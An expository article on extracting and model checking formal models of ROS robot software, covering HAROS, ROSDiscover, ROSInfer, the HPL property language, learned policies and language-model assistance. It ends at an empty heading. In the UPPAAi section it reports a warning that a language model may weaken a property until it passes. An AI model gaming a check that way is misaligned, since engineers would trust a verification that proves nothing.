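# Extracting and model checking formal models of ROS robot software, and what this offers for learned controllers

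## What is a ROS robot's software, and what does model checking it mean?

The Robot Operating System (ROS) is an open-source collection of libraries and tools for building robot software. Despite its name, it runs on top of an operating system, usually Linux, and carries data between the separate programs that control a robot. Model checking is a computer science technique for finding out whether a system can ever break a stated rule. An engineer describes the system as a finite set of states with the allowed steps between them, and a program searches the possible sequences of steps for one that breaks the rule.

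Researchers have applied model checking to ROS software by building the finite description from a robot's own source code and then searching it. The method suits programs that people wrote line by line. But many robots now also run a neural network as one of their programs, and its behaviour depends on numbers set by training rather than by a programmer.

### Nodes, topics and launch files

A small wheeled robot with a bumper, a controller and two motors might run three programs, called nodes. The bumper node reads a switch, the controller node works out a speed, and the motor node turns that speed into wheel motion. Nodes exchange messages, which are records with fixed fields, over named channels called topics. The bumper node publishes on `/bumper`. The controller node subscribes to `/bumper` and publishes velocity commands on `/cmd_vel`. The motor node subscribes to `/cmd_vel`.

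The ROS 2 documentation's *Basic Concepts* describes this mechanism as strongly typed and anonymous. "Typed" means each topic carries one kind of message, so a velocity command always has the same numeric fields for linear and angular speed. "Anonymous" means a publisher does not address its messages to specific nodes, so the controller's source code does not show which node, if any, will act on its commands.

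ROS has services for exchanges that need an answer. One node sends a request and another returns a response. For example, the motor node might offer a service that switches the motors on. Settings such as a top speed are stored in parameters, which a node looks up by name.

Most of a node's code sits in callbacks, functions that ROS runs when something happens. In the controller, a message on `/bumper` triggers one callback, and a timer that expires every tenth of a second triggers another, which publishes the next speed. The executor, described in *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (Casini, Chen and colleagues, 2026), chooses which callback runs next. By default, it finishes each callback before it starts another. It works in rounds, collecting the callbacks that are ready and running them all before it looks for more. From the Foxy release to the Iron release,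 it ran timers before messages within a round, regardless of which came first. Later development work on the Jazzy release moved towards first come, first served. A timer that expires twice during a busy round may run its callback only once.

A launch configuration determines which nodes start, what parameters they get, and which topics are renamed, so the same three programs can make up quite different robots. For example, if a launch file renames the controller's output to `/cmd_vel_raw` and starts a fourth node that filters `/cmd_vel_raw` into `/cmd_vel`, the controller no longer commands the motors directly, although its code is unchanged. The computation graph is the map of running nodes and their connections. *The High-Assurance ROS Framework* (Santos, Cunha and Macedo, 2021) presents HAROS, a tool that extracts these graphs from source code. The user has to supply a list of launch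 files for each robot, because ROS has no well-defined notion of a complete application.

ROS has two incompatible generations: ROS 1, which appeared in 2007, and ROS 2, a 2017 redesign meant partly to support time-critical programs. ROS 1 passed messages through its own publish/subscribe layer, whereas ROS 2 lets the developer choose among several communication products behind a common interface. ROS 2 also standardises how a node starts up and shuts down, and it accepts launch files in XML, YAML or Python. Because a Python launch file is itself a program, its configuration can be hard to read without running it.

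Support for ROS 1 ended on 31 May 2025. Writing for the ROS team in *Upcoming ROS 1 End of Life*, Scott (2024) explained that existing robots would keep working but get no more bug fixes or security updates, and that ROS 2 already made up almost 80% of downloads by September 2024. According to *Distributions* in the ROS 2 documentation, Kilted is supported until December 2026, Humble until May 2027, Jazzy until May 2029, and the newest release, Lyrical Luth of May 2026, until May 2031. The research literature has been slower to move to ROS 2. In 2021, Santos and colleagues still listed it as future work for HAROS.

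### A finite model, checked by hand

A finite model consists of a finite set of states *S*, a set of initial states *I* inside *S*, and a transition relation, which lists the pairs of states (*s*, *s′*) for which the system can step from *s* to *s′*. A run is a sequence of states that begins in *I* and follows the transitions. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly richer version that also names the action behind each step and labels each state with the basic facts true in it.

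Suppose the wheeled robot must never drive before its controller has handled a reading from the bumper. Three states are enough to study this:

- Waiting: the controller has handled no reading and has sent no drive command.
- Driving: the controller has handled a reading and has sent a drive command.
- Blind: the controller has sent a drive command without having handled a reading.

The only initial state is Waiting. The timer callback first checks whether a reading has arrived and returns at once if none has. This gives the transitions Waiting → Waiting (the timer expires and nothing happens), Waiting → Driving (a reading arrives and the next timer callback sends a command; the model combines these into one step) and Driving → Driving. A reading that arrives late gives the transition Blind → Driving.

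The search starts with the set {Waiting}. One step from Waiting leads to Waiting or Driving, so the set grows to {Waiting, Driving}. One step from Driving leads only to Driving, so the set stops growing and now contains every state that any run can reach. Blind is not in the set, so the rule holds for runs of any length, even though the search took two rounds.

Removing the test from the timer callback adds one transition to the model, Waiting → Blind. The same search then finds Blind in its first round, and the checker returns the path that led there (Waiting, Blind), which is called a counterexample. An engineer can translate it back into events on the robot: the nodes start, the timer expires, and the wheels turn before any bumper reading has reached the controller's code. This can happen even if a bumper message is already in the queue, because in ROS 2 releases from Foxy to Iron the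 executor runs a ready timer first.

Real models are larger, and the number of possible states multiplies with each part added. HAROS's demonstration robot has a bumper message with eight valid values, 0 to 7. A queue holding ten of these messages has 8¹⁰ possible contents, a little over a billion, not counting the states of the nodes at either end.

### Always, eventually, once

Engineers state the rules in temporal logic, which adds words about time to "and", "or" and "not". "Always *p*" holds at a point in a run if *p* is true there and at every later point. "Eventually *p*" holds if *p* is true there or at some later point. "Once *p*" holds if *p* is true there or was true at some earlier point.

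Santos and colleagues illustrate "always" with the rule that no message on `/bumper` ever carries a value below 0 or above 7. They illustrate "eventually" with the rule that a stop command eventually follows every bumper message. The rule about the blind start also needs "once", meaning "at some point in the past". Whenever the controller sends a drive command, it must already have handled a bumper reading. This version refers only to messages, so nobody has to think of a state called Blind to write it.

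The bumper range and the blind start are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. A finite run is enough to refute one, such as a run containing a message with the value 9 or an early drive command. The stop response is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. No finite run can refute it, because the stop command could still come later.

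A checker refutes a liveness property by finding a loop that the system can stay in forever. In the three-state model, even the correct controller fails the property that the robot eventually drives, because it can stay in the first state, Waiting, forever. This happens if the bumper node dies, since the test that makes the controller safe also keeps the robot still until a reading arrives. An engineer who trusts the bumper node can add the assumption that a reading eventually arrives, and then the property holds.

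"Eventually" is a weak requirement for a robot about to hit somebody, because a stop command an hour after the collision satisfies it. A better requirement is "a stop follows within 0.2 seconds", which is a safety property again, because 0.2 seconds without a stop are enough to refute it. Manganaris and colleagues describe an extension, signal temporal logic, that attaches such time intervals to the temporal words. Checking them requires a model that includes time, which the three-state model does not.

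### False alarms and missed faults

The hand search above was exhaustive, meaning it covered every reachable state. When a model is too large for that, a bounded check explores it only up to a chosen scope, which is a limit on the number of steps, messages or values. Any violation it finds can really occur in the model, but a check that allows ten messages will miss a fault that needs eleven. A bounded check can still cover every reachable state if the bound is large enough. In the three-state model, a bound of one step is enough, because every reachable state is within one step of the start. For a model of a whole robot, the engineer seldom knows what bound would be large enough.

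Another kind of error arises when the model does not match the robot. An over-approximation is a model that allows every behaviour of the real system and possibly others. Suppose the test in the timer callback depends on a parameter whose value the extraction tool cannot determine. The tool can allow both outcomes, which adds the transition Waiting → Blind whether or not the real program can take it. A proof on this model also holds for the robot, because the model includes everything the robot can do, but a counterexample may be a false alarm. Over-approximation can also handle differences between executors. A model that lets ready timers and messages run in either order covers both Iron's behaviour and the newer ordering, but it also allows some runs that neither would produce.

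An under-approximation allows only some of the real behaviours. For example, a tool may miss a publisher because the program builds the topic's name at run time, and the model then leaves out that publisher's messages. If every behaviour in the model is real, any counterexample is real too. But if the checker finds no counterexample, the software may still have a fault involving the missing messages.

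A model extracted from source code can easily allow behaviour that the code rules out, because a condition is too loose, and also leave out behaviour that the code has, because a publisher is missing. A result from the model checker may then not hold for the code, whether it is a counterexample or a report that the property holds. Someone has to check the counterexample against the code or, if the property holds in the model, argue that the extraction missed nothing relevant.

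### A learned policy inside a node

A policy is a rule that maps a robot's observations to actions. In a learned policy, the rule is a neural network, which turns a list of numbers into a shorter list through several layers of weighted sums with simple nonlinear functions between them. The robots below are usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which a computer runs the robot through many simulated trials and adjusts the weights to increase its score. Engineers then save the weights to a file, and the robot evaluates the network without further training.

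*Sim-to-Real Transfer for Mobile Robots with Reinforcement Learning* (Salimpour, Peña-Queralta and colleagues, 2025) outlines a ROS 2 node that does this for a small wheeled robot. When it starts, the node loads the network from a file, subscribes to the laser scanner and to odometry (the robot's estimate of its own position and motion), and creates a publisher for `/cmd_vel`. Two callbacks store the latest scan and position. A control function assembles the observation, runs the network on it and publishes the result. The observation has 124 numbers: 120 laser distances, the distance and angle to the goal, and the previous linear and angular velocities. The network outputs a forward speed and a turning speed. On a real TurtleBot 4 Lite, the policy succeeded in 35 of 40 trials among stationary obstacles.

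On the computation graph, this node looks much like the hand-written controller, with sensor topics going in and velocity commands coming out. The action specification limits forward speed to between 0.1 and 0.5 metres per second, so a stop command would have to come from code outside the network.

Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *LoComposition*, document a larger deployment, on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that walked over platforms and ramps. The items of its observation add up to 188 numbers:

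| Part of the observation | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Commanded velocity (forward, sideways, turning) | 3 |
| Angular velocity of the body | 3 |
| Direction of gravity | 3 |
| Joint positions | 12 |
| Joint velocities | 12 |
| Previous action | 12 |
| Terrain heights on a 13 × 11 grid | 143 |

The action is twelve joint-position offsets from a standing pose. The network has three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, and about 260,000 weights in total. A C++ controller node runs the network 50 times a second, and another loop resends the latest joint targets to the robot 500 times a second.

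A lot of ordinary code surrounds the network. One ROS 2 package builds a height map from laser data. Another node cuts out the patch around the robot and puts a fill value wherever the map has no valid height. At start-up, the software switches the robot to low-level control, moves the joints to the standing pose, holds that pose briefly, and only then enables the policy's actions. This sequence is a real-robot version of the blind-start example, and the property is that whenever a policy action reaches the joints, the robot must already have reached its standing pose at least once.

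The robot completed four of five attempts at the hardest course and all fifteen at the three easier ones. Kordos and colleagues trained the policy under limits on joint torque, speed and acceleration, among others, and they note that this reduces violations but gives no formal guarantee at run time. The timing of messages also affects how well a robot with a learned controller walks. When every action arrived 20 milliseconds (one control period) late in simulation, the error in the robot's velocity rose from 0.19 to 0.26 metres per second, and from 0.17 to 0.47 in a variant trained without a penalty on energy use.

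Other teams use a similar arrangement. The legged robots in *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) also run their policies at 50 Hz, inside ROS 2's control framework. In *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the policy for a simulated car-like robot takes in 45 numbers and outputs two every tenth of a second. In the thesis *Design and implementation of a reinforcement learning policy deployment pipeline*, a real excavator uses one node to build the observation and another to run the network. NVIDIA's *Isaac ROS Physical AI* (2026) provides the arrangement as a ready-made set of packages, which runs a balance and walking policy on the Unitree G1 humanoid.

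The instructions that come with such software contain rules a model checker could use. NVIDIA's *Running a Reinforcement Learning Policy through ROS 2 and Isaac Sim*, a tutorial for a simulated humanoid, warns that the robot will fall over if the simulation starts before the policy node does, or if anyone commands a speed above 0.75 or a step backwards. The start order and the command range are properties of launch files and messages, and a tool might well establish them from source code. Whether the robot stays upright when both are correct depends on the policy's weights and on physics. Which parts of such a robot can a tool extract and check, and what can stand in for the rest?

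## How is a model extracted from ROS source code?

ROS nodes exchange messages through a few standard library calls, so an extraction tool can search for those calls. In an arbitrary C++ program, which can send data to another program in many ways, the tool would have to check almost every line. A ROS 1 node written in C++ creates a publisher by calling `advertise`, sends each message by calling `publish`, and receives messages by passing a callback to `subscribe`. ROS 2 has close equivalents, such as `create_publisher`. Once the tool finds a call, it can work backwards to find the topic's name and the conditions under which the call runs.

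Launch files also help because they define much of how the nodes connect in one place, and most robots keep the same nodes and connections after startup. Many robots also share a small core of standard packages, so if a package is too complicated to analyse, an engineer can describe it by hand once and reuse the description.

Tools extract models at two levels. The computation graph shows which nodes can exchange messages. A behavioural model of a node shows what makes it send a message, such as an incoming message or a timer. Most tools extract only the graph.

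### Recovering the computation graph

*Static-time Extraction and Analysis of the ROS Computation Graph* (Santos, Cunha and Macedo, 2019) describes how HAROS builds the graph. HAROS reads the launch files in order, much as ROS's own launcher does, but records each node, parameter and renamed topic instead of starting anything. It then reads the build files to find which source files make up each program. It parses those files into syntax trees, which represent the code as nested expressions, and searches the trees for ROS calls. If a call's argument is a variable rather than a fixed string, HAROS tries to trace the variable back to a value.

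The running example has two nodes. The talker publishes on `monologue` and the listener subscribes to `chatter`, so they look unconnected from the C++ code alone. The launch file renames the talker's topic to `chatter`, and HAROS draws the link, keeping the original name so that a developer can find the line it came from. The talker also reads a parameter whose name a user types in when the program runs. Analysis cannot recover that name, so HAROS puts a question mark in the graph and highlights the parameters it could stand for, in this case only `frequency`.

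HAROS treats conditional creation similarly. If a node creates a publisher inside an `if` statement whose condition HAROS cannot evaluate, HAROS adds the publisher to the graph as conditional and attaches the condition. A later analysis can then over-approximate by allowing for both cases.

When HAROS cannot resolve a name, the user can supply a hint, such as "this node publishes this type of message on this topic". TurtleBot2, a small research robot, needed seven hints, partly because its code subscribes in a loop to a list of topics held in a parameter. AgRob V16, a robot for steep vineyards, needed 13, four of them for a graphical interface in Python, which HAROS could not parse at the time. The 2021 version also parses Python. Santos and colleagues put the average at one hint for every ten entities in the graph. A wrong hint makes the graph wrong, and HAROS cannot detect the mistake because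 it could not resolve the code that the hint describes.

Nodes share the positions of the robot's parts through the tf2 library, which has an interface separate from the basic calls. HAROS did not follow this interface, so parts of the AgRob V16 graph stayed disconnected even with all the hints.

Once HAROS has a graph, developers can search it with a query language. This query lists every node with a renamed topic:

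`for n in <configs/nodes> where len(n.remaps) > 0 return n`

Longer queries look for publishers and subscribers that use different message types for the same topic, or for unconnected topics with similar names, which often mean that someone renamed the topic at one end but not the other. Another query checks whether every node's output reaches the robot's base, directly or through other nodes. On AgRob V16, the queries found topic names written in absolute form. If two copies of a robot with such names share a network, each is likely to receive the other's sensor data.

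A query inspects one fixed graph, not sequences of events, so it cannot show that a stop command follows a bumper message. HAROS has a separate model-checking plug-in for that, which relies on hand-written descriptions of what each node does.

### Topic names that depend on other values

An earlier survey of ROS code by the HAROS team found that about three quarters of the topic names in ROS calls are fixed strings. *ROSDiscover* (Timperley, Dürschmid et al., 2022) tries to resolve the remaining names. It summarises each relevant function as a short list of its effects on the graph, with placeholders for values not yet determined.

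One example is a function that reads a parameter called `pose_topic`, subscribes to the topic the parameter names, and creates a publisher on a topic whose name the caller passes in. The function's summary records these steps symbolically, with placeholders for the parameter's value and the argument. ROSDiscover fills in the argument when it reaches a call to the function. When it reads the launch file, it fills in the parameter and applies any renaming. The same summary can therefore serve two copies of a camera node, one subscribed to the left camera and the other to the right.

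Timperley and colleagues ran the tool on five open-source systems: AutoRally, a small off-road racing car; Autoware, a large self-driving package; and the robots Fetch, Husky and TurtleBot. It resolved every argument in 87% of the ROS calls it found. About 15% of the nodes contained at least one call it could not fully resolve, and in Autoware the share was 32%. These figures exclude 29 nodes on which the analysis crashed.

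One call in AutoRally is unresolved because its topic names depend on the contents of a table when the code runs. The car accepts commands from several sources, and the code loops over a table of these sources, adds `/chassisCommand` to each one's name, and subscribes to the resulting topic. A person could look up the table's contents and write them down, and ROSDiscover accepts hand-written models for such nodes. The evaluation used 15 hand-written models, averaging 29 lines each, and ten of these were for nodes associated with the Gazebo simulator.

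Timperley and colleagues ran three of the robots in simulation and compared the recovered graphs with the observed ones. The recovered graphs missed four of the 44 observed elements (publishers, subscribers and services) and included three that did not appear in simulation. Plug-ins and libraries loaded at run time caused most of the omissions. The comparison is small, and the simulated runs may also have missed parts of the graph that appear only in unusual circumstances.

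Errors in the extracted graph matter because they can hide wiring faults in real systems. In one change to Autoware, developers shortened a set of topic names by dropping the ending `_class`, but three subscribing nodes kept the old names. The nodes kept running but received nothing, and the developers took two months to find and fix the fault. ROSDiscover catches such cases with rules that flag unconnected publishers and subscribers with similar names or types. It found eight of 19 documented faults. It could have detected another eight if it had recovered the full graph, so incomplete extraction caused more of the misses than the rules did. The rules also raised 15 alarms on the three simulated robots, which Timperley and colleagues assumed were correctly wired.

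### Inferring when a node sends a message

The graph shows that a planner subscribes to a position and publishes a waypoint, but not whether it needs the position before it can publish. *ROSInfer* (Dürschmid, Timperley and colleagues, 2024) extends ROSDiscover to recover this kind of behaviour from C++ code.

ROSInfer describes each node as a state machine with five parts, *C* = (*S*, *s*₀, *I*, *O*, *δ*):

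- *S* is the set of states. A state is a record of named variables, such as a flag that is true or false.
- *s*₀ is the initial state.
- *I* is the set of triggers: a message arriving on a topic, a periodic tick at some frequency, or an event such as the node starting.
- *O* is the set of outputs: a message on a topic, or the empty output *ε* when only the state changes.
- *δ* : *S* × *I* ⇀ *O* × *S* gives the output and the next state for a given state and trigger. The half-arrow means that *δ* is partial. If it has no entry for some pair, the node does nothing.

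The paper's example is a simplified version of an Autoware planner, `lattice_trajectory_gen`. A flag, `g_pose_set`, starts as false. A callback for the topic `odom_pose`, which carries the vehicle's position, sets the flag to true. The main loop runs ten times a second. It does nothing but sleep while the flag is false, and publishes a marker on `next_waypoint_mark` on every iteration once the flag is true. ROSInfer turns this code into a state machine in five steps.

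1. It finds the ROS calls. Here it finds the subscription to `odom_pose`, the publisher on `next_waypoint_mark`, and a call that makes the loop sleep until the next tenth of a second, which gives a target frequency of 10 Hz. An ordinary sleep of fixed length would give only an upper limit on the frequency, since the rest of the loop takes time too.
2. It matches the calls against common patterns. A `publish` call that a subscriber's callback can reach is reactive, meaning that the incoming message causes the outgoing one. A `publish` call in an endless loop that also sleeps is periodic, as it is here.
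3. It looks for state variables. A variable qualifies if it belongs to the whole node rather than to one function, and if it helps decide whether the node sends a message or changes state. `g_pose_set` meets both conditions.
4. It works out the transitions by collecting the conditions on the way to each `publish` call or assignment. The planner reaches `publish` only when `g_pose_set` is true, and the callback sets the flag whatever its previous value.
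5. It finds the initial values. The declaration sets `g_pose_set` to false.

The result has two states and two rules:

| `g_pose_set` before | Trigger | Output | `g_pose_set` after |
|---|---|---|---|
| true or false | message on `odom_pose` | none (*ε*) | true |
| true | 10 Hz tick | message on `next_waypoint_mark` | true |

No rule covers a tick while the flag is false, so the planner publishes nothing. It has the same structure as the wheeled robot whose controller must handle a bumper reading before it drives, and the same search shows that no marker ever precedes a position.

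The planner can also wait forever. In one faulty version of Autoware, no node published `odom_pose`. ROSDiscover could not flag this as an error, because a subscription without a publisher is often harmless and its graph does not show which inputs a node needs. ROSInfer combines the state machines of all the nodes into a specification in TLA+, a language for describing systems that change in steps. A checker can then test whether the planner eventually publishes, and in this version it does not. Dürschmid and colleagues found this fault and two similar ones in Autoware. All three were already documented, and the team supplied the list of nodes, the expected output and the parameter values. The result therefore shows that the models can expose known faults, but not that the tool can find new ones unaided.

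### Unknown values and message contents

When ROSInfer cannot work out a value, it marks it as unknown with the symbol ⊤ ("top"). A typical case is a publishing frequency that the node reads from a parameter. ⊤ also keeps the models finite. State variables can be numbers or strings, but ROSInfer reduces the right-hand side of each assignment to a constant if it can and to ⊤ otherwise, so each variable takes only finitely many values. For example, a counter that goes up by one with every message becomes ⊤ after its first increase.

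Either an engineer replaces the unknown value ⊤ with the true value, or a checker allows it to take any value. The second option is an over-approximation, so proofs remain valid as long as the rest of the model is complete.

ROSInfer leaves out the contents of messages to keep its models simple. Its model of the planner records whether a position has arrived, but not where the vehicle is. For a node that publishes velocity commands, such a model can show that the node sends a command ten times a second and only after a sensor reading, but not what speed it commands. We also can't use these models to check the rule that a bumper value must lie between 0 and 7. Another tool might recover some of these values from the text of hand-written code, but a learned policy computes them from trained weights.

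### How much does ROSInfer miss?

Dürschmid and colleagues tested ROSInfer on the same five systems, which contain 550 distinct nodes. The analysis crashed on 16 of them. In the other 534, ROSInfer found 638 `publish` calls and identified the trigger for 87%. This percentage excludes calls that ROSInfer did not detect, such as those in libraries without source code. The percentage was lowest in AutoRally, at 66%, because many of that car's nodes respond to devices on serial ports through project-specific code rather than to ROS messages.

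To measure what the tool had overlooked, two of the researchers spent about 120 hours writing 155 reference models by hand. Both independently modelled 21 of the nodes, and their models agreed completely for 86% of these. In one of the other cases, a researcher had missed a kind of publishing behaviour, so experts reading the code can overlook behaviours too. The comparison with ROSInfer used 149 of the models. Recall is the share of the behaviours in the reference models that the tool found, and precision is the share of the tool's findings that appear in the reference models.

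| Part of the model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic behaviour | 93% (39 of 42) | 100% |
| Reactive behaviour | 82% (167 of 204) | 91% |
| State variables | 71% (34 of 48) | 76% |
| State transitions | 69% (45 of 65) | 88% |

Of the 149 models, 119 come from Autoware, so the averages mostly reflect one project's coding style. In AutoRally, ROSInfer found 11 of 21 reactive behaviours and one of four state transitions.

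Some omissions come from ordinary programming habits. Another Autoware node publishes only after checking that three lists are not empty. A programmer can easily see that the node is waiting for three messages, but ROSInfer does not recover the state machine because doing so would require modeling how the lists work. Dürschmid and colleagues suggest coding guidelines to avoid these cases, such as storing each node's state in explicit variables with explicit initial values.

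A missed `publish` call makes the model an under-approximation, meaning it omits something the real robot can do. ROSInfer missed some behaviour in a joystick node on the Fetch robot because the program chooses at run time which version of a function to call. If the missing behaviour were a velocity command, a checker could prove that the robot never drives before its controller has handled a bumper reading, even though a person with a joystick could drive the real robot straight away.

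A missed transition can hide even more. If ROSInfer overlooked the line that sets `g_pose_set` to true, the planner in the model would never publish a message. Every safety property of its messages would then hold, because there would be no messages to violate it. The property that the planner eventually publishes would fail, and this false alarm would at least give the engineer something to investigate.

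By contrast, missing a condition adds behavior to the model. Without the flag test, the model would allow markers before the first position, so checking it could raise false alarms but not hide a safety violation.

The ⊤ values are easier to deal with than missing behaviour, because ROSInfer identifies the line of code it could not resolve, whereas nothing in the model marks behaviour that the tool missed. An engineer can look for missing behaviour by running the robot and comparing the recorded messages with the model, although a recording covers only the situations that came up during the run. A recording also shows only the order of messages, not whether one caused another, which is why Dürschmid and colleagues analysed code instead of learning state machines from recordings.

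The tool's main advantage over an engineer is speed. It took about 37 seconds per node and just under four hours for all of Autoware. When the code changes, it needs to reanalyse only the affected nodes.

### Language models as extractors

Language models can read code without a fixed list of calls and patterns, so they might recover what these tools miss. In *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?*, Duits, El Moutaouakil and Malavolta (2026) tested whether language models can answer questions about a computation graph they are given, which is a narrower skill than recovering the graph from code. They ran three ROS 2 systems with 2, 8 and 40 nodes, recorded each system's graph as structured text, and gave it to nine models released in the first half of 2025. Each model answered the same 1,230 questions, such as whether a certain node publishes on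 a certain topic or which services it provides.

The average accuracy across models and systems was 98.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question correctly. Of the 300 wrong answers, 249 concerned the largest system, and 297 were about whether one node can send anything to another through a topic or service. Nearly all of these 297 involved `/parameter_events`, a topic on which every ROS 2 node publishes changes to its parameters by default. Duits and colleagues counted it as a communication path. Some answers omitted it, and others listed it but treated it as a system-wide channel that does not really connect two nodes. GPT-4.1 answered that there was no path in 89 of 107 such cases.

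That disagreement is partly about definitions, and many engineers would also leave `/parameter_events` out of a diagram. The topic can matter for model checking, because a node that reacts to another node's parameter change has received information from that node. But the study provides little evidence about extraction, since the language models were given a complete graph from a running system and did not have the source code.

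In *Modeling and Recovering Hierarchical Structural Architectures of ROS 2 Systems*, Benchat and colleagues (2026) extracted models from code and launch files. They combined conventional extraction with language-model agents that assemble the nodes into subsystems, and tested the method on three repositories. The recovered models were mostly correct, but they left out a lot as the repositories became more complex. In one repository, precision for subsystems was 1.00 and average recall was 0.35, so everything in the diagrams was correct but about two thirds of the structure was missing. Benchat and colleagues attribute the gaps to connections that launch files leave implicit.

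The systems were also small. A follow-up, *Towards LLM-Assisted Architecture Recovery for Real-World ROS 2 Systems* (2026), uses a repository with ten Python nodes, 20 topics and one launch file, and describes it as substantially more complex than the three earlier systems. Autoware, by comparison, had 230 nodes in the ROSInfer evaluation.

Language models may be more useful for writing formal models than for extracting them from source code. *UPPAAi* (Dolog, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents an extension that connects a language model to UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks and deadlines. The user describes a system or asks about an existing model, the language model drafts or changes the states, clocks and properties, and UPPAAL checks them. If a property fails, the language model can use the counterexample to suggest a repair.

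The researchers tried this with Claude on seven cases, none of which involved ROS. One was an old model of cars changing lanes that they had repeatedly failed to fix. Claude found and repaired two faults in it in a single session. In another case, a conveyor belt had to push black boxes off and let red ones pass. Claude traced the failure to a single timer, which a second black box reset before the first had reached the piston. Claude gave each box its own timer, and the properties then held.

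Model checking also corrected two of Claude's predictions. Claude predicted that removing a time limit from a standard protocol, which lets only one process at a time use a shared resource, would let two processes use it at once. UPPAAL showed that this would not happen, but that the processes could get stuck. In a network example, Claude put the probability of a missed deadline at 1 in 64, but a full search found a second failing case, which doubled the probability to 1 in 32.

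This reduces the work of producing the hand-written parts that the ROS tools still need, such as a model of a node that ROSDiscover cannot analyse, but those parts may still be wrong. UPPAAL can refute a wrong claim about a model, but it cannot detect that the model has left out a publisher, because it has no access to the robot's code. Dolog and colleagues warn that a language model can also choose the wrong abstraction, or weaken a property until it passes. One of their precautions is to break the model deliberately and trust a property only if it then fails. This exposes properties that could never fail, but not behaviour missing from the model.

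### Which tools work with ROS 2?

The published versions of HAROS, ROSDiscover and ROSInfer all analyse ROS 1, which no longer receives updates. The newer tools that read ROS 2 source code recover graphs, and none of the ones described below infers the kind of state machine that ROSInfer produces.

*ROS 2 Inspector*, an open-source tool in its first alpha release, reads C++, Python and launch files, draws the graph, and checks it against rules that the user sets. When its developer presented it on the ROS community forum, another developer objected that only a compiler can parse C++ reliably and that running the robot and inspecting the live graph would be better. The tool's developer accepted much of this. The tool does not yet determine message types that C++ templates leave open, or launch settings computed during launch. A live graph avoids these problems, but it needs a working robot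 or simulator and shows only the configuration being run. Supull's *ros2grapher* (2026) also works without a running system, but reads only Python.

| Tool | ROS version | Languages | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAROS | ROS 1 | C++, Python | Graph |
| ROSDiscover | ROS 1 | C++ | Graph |
| ROSInfer | ROS 1 | C++ | Graph and node behaviour |
| *ROS 2 Inspector* | ROS 2 | C++, Python | Graph |
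| *ros2grapher* | ROS 2 | Python | Graph |

Developers can avoid some of this extraction by listing a node's publishers and subscribers in a separate file. *Declarative node interfaces + Static recovery of the ROS Graph*, a post on the same forum, introduces a package called cake that generates the ROS code for them from this file during the build. A tool can then read the node's connections from the file instead of searching the C++ for them, but it still has to analyse the rest of the code to find out when the node sends messages on its topics.

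## How are safety properties checked on the extracted model?

The graph that HAROS extracts does not show when a node sends a message or what the message contains. *Verification of system-wide safety properties of ROS applications* (Carvalho, Cunha and colleagues, 2020) describes a HAROS plug-in that gets this information from short rules engineers write about each node. The plug-in combines the rules with the graph and checks the resulting model against properties of the whole system.

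| Part of the model | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Nodes, topics and connections | HAROS extracts them from code and launch files |
| How ROS delivers messages | Built into the plug-in |
| How each node behaves | Engineers write it |
| Properties of the whole system | Engineers write them |
| Size of the search | Engineers set it |

The plug-in treats the engineers' rules for each node as axioms, statements that the checker assumes to be true, instead of analysing the node's code to find out how it behaves. A successful check therefore means that the system has the property if every node obeys its rules. Santos and colleagues leave it to other tools, mainly a test generator, to check whether nodes do so.

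This arrangement lets engineers leave a node's behaviour partly open, describe a third-party node without analysing its code, and reuse the description on another robot.

### A language for rules about messages

Engineers write both the node rules and the system properties in HPL, HAROS's property language. Each rule has a scope, which sets when it applies, and a pattern. The scope `globally` covers the whole run, and `after … until …` covers the stretch between two messages. The plug-in supports four patterns:

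- `no A`: message A never occurs.
- `B requires A`: B occurs only if A has occurred before.
- `some A`: A eventually occurs.
- `A causes B`: every A is eventually followed by a B.

The patterns `no` and `requires` express safety properties, while `some` and `causes` express liveness properties. A and B each stand for a topic, usually with conditions on the message's fields. For example, `/dat{val=0}` means a message on `/dat` whose `val` field is 0. In HPL, the rule against the blind start is `globally: /cmd_vel requires /bumper`.

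### Teleop, Base and Controller

Carvalho and colleagues explain the method using an example with three nodes. Teleop publishes a person's commands on `/tel`. Base receives commands on `/cmd` and publishes sensor readings on `/dat`, where 1 means all is well and 0 means danger. Controller subscribes to `/tel` and `/dat` and publishes messages on `/cmd`, each containing a number, `val`, and a text, `msg`.

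Teleop and Base have one rule each:

- `globally: no /tel{val not in 0 to 100}`. Teleop sends only values from 0 to 100.
- `globally: no /dat{val not in [0,1]}`. Base sends only 0 or 1.

Controller has four:

- `after /dat{val=0} until /dat{val!=0}: no /cmd{val!=0}`. From a danger reading until the next all-clear, every command is 0.
- `globally: /cmd{val=0} requires /tel{val=0} || /dat{val=0}`. A command of 0 needs an earlier 0 from Teleop or an earlier danger reading.
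- `globally: /cmd{val!=0} as m requires /tel{val=$m.val}`. Any other command repeats a value that Teleop has already sent.
- `globally: /dat{val=0} causes /cmd{val=0, msg="stop"}`. A danger reading eventually leads to a command of 0 with the text "stop".

The paper prints the end of the `after … until` rule as `val!=1`, which would leave the restriction in force after an all-clear. The conference slides by Carvalho and colleagues have `val!=0`, which fits the paper's explanation. The results do not depend on this rule, but the error shows how easily one character can change the meaning of a hand-written description.

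The engineers then want to know whether two properties hold for the system as a whole:

- `globally: no /cmd{val not in 0 to 100}`. No command lies outside the range 0 to 100.
- `globally: /cmd{msg="stop"} requires /dat{val=0}`. The text "stop" appears only after a danger reading.

The range property holds. A command of 500, for example, cannot appear on `/cmd`. Only Controller publishes there, and its rules allow a nonzero command only if Controller has received the same value on `/tel`. Only Teleop publishes on `/tel`, and it never sends 500. This result depends on the extracted graph as well as the rules. If a launch file started another publisher on `/tel` whose behaviour nobody had described, the model would allow it to send 500, and the property would fail.

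The "stop" property fails because the rules require Controller to send "stop" after a danger reading but do not forbid it at other times. For example, without breaking any rule, Teleop can send 0 and Controller can receive it and publish a command of 0 with the text "stop", even though Base has sent nothing.

If the real Controller's code prevents this, the counterexample is a false alarm caused by an incomplete description, and the engineer can add the missing rule to Controller. But that rule would be word for word the same as the system property. The check would then pass, leaving only the question of whether Controller's code obeys the rule, which the plug-in does not examine.

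### Inboxes and outboxes

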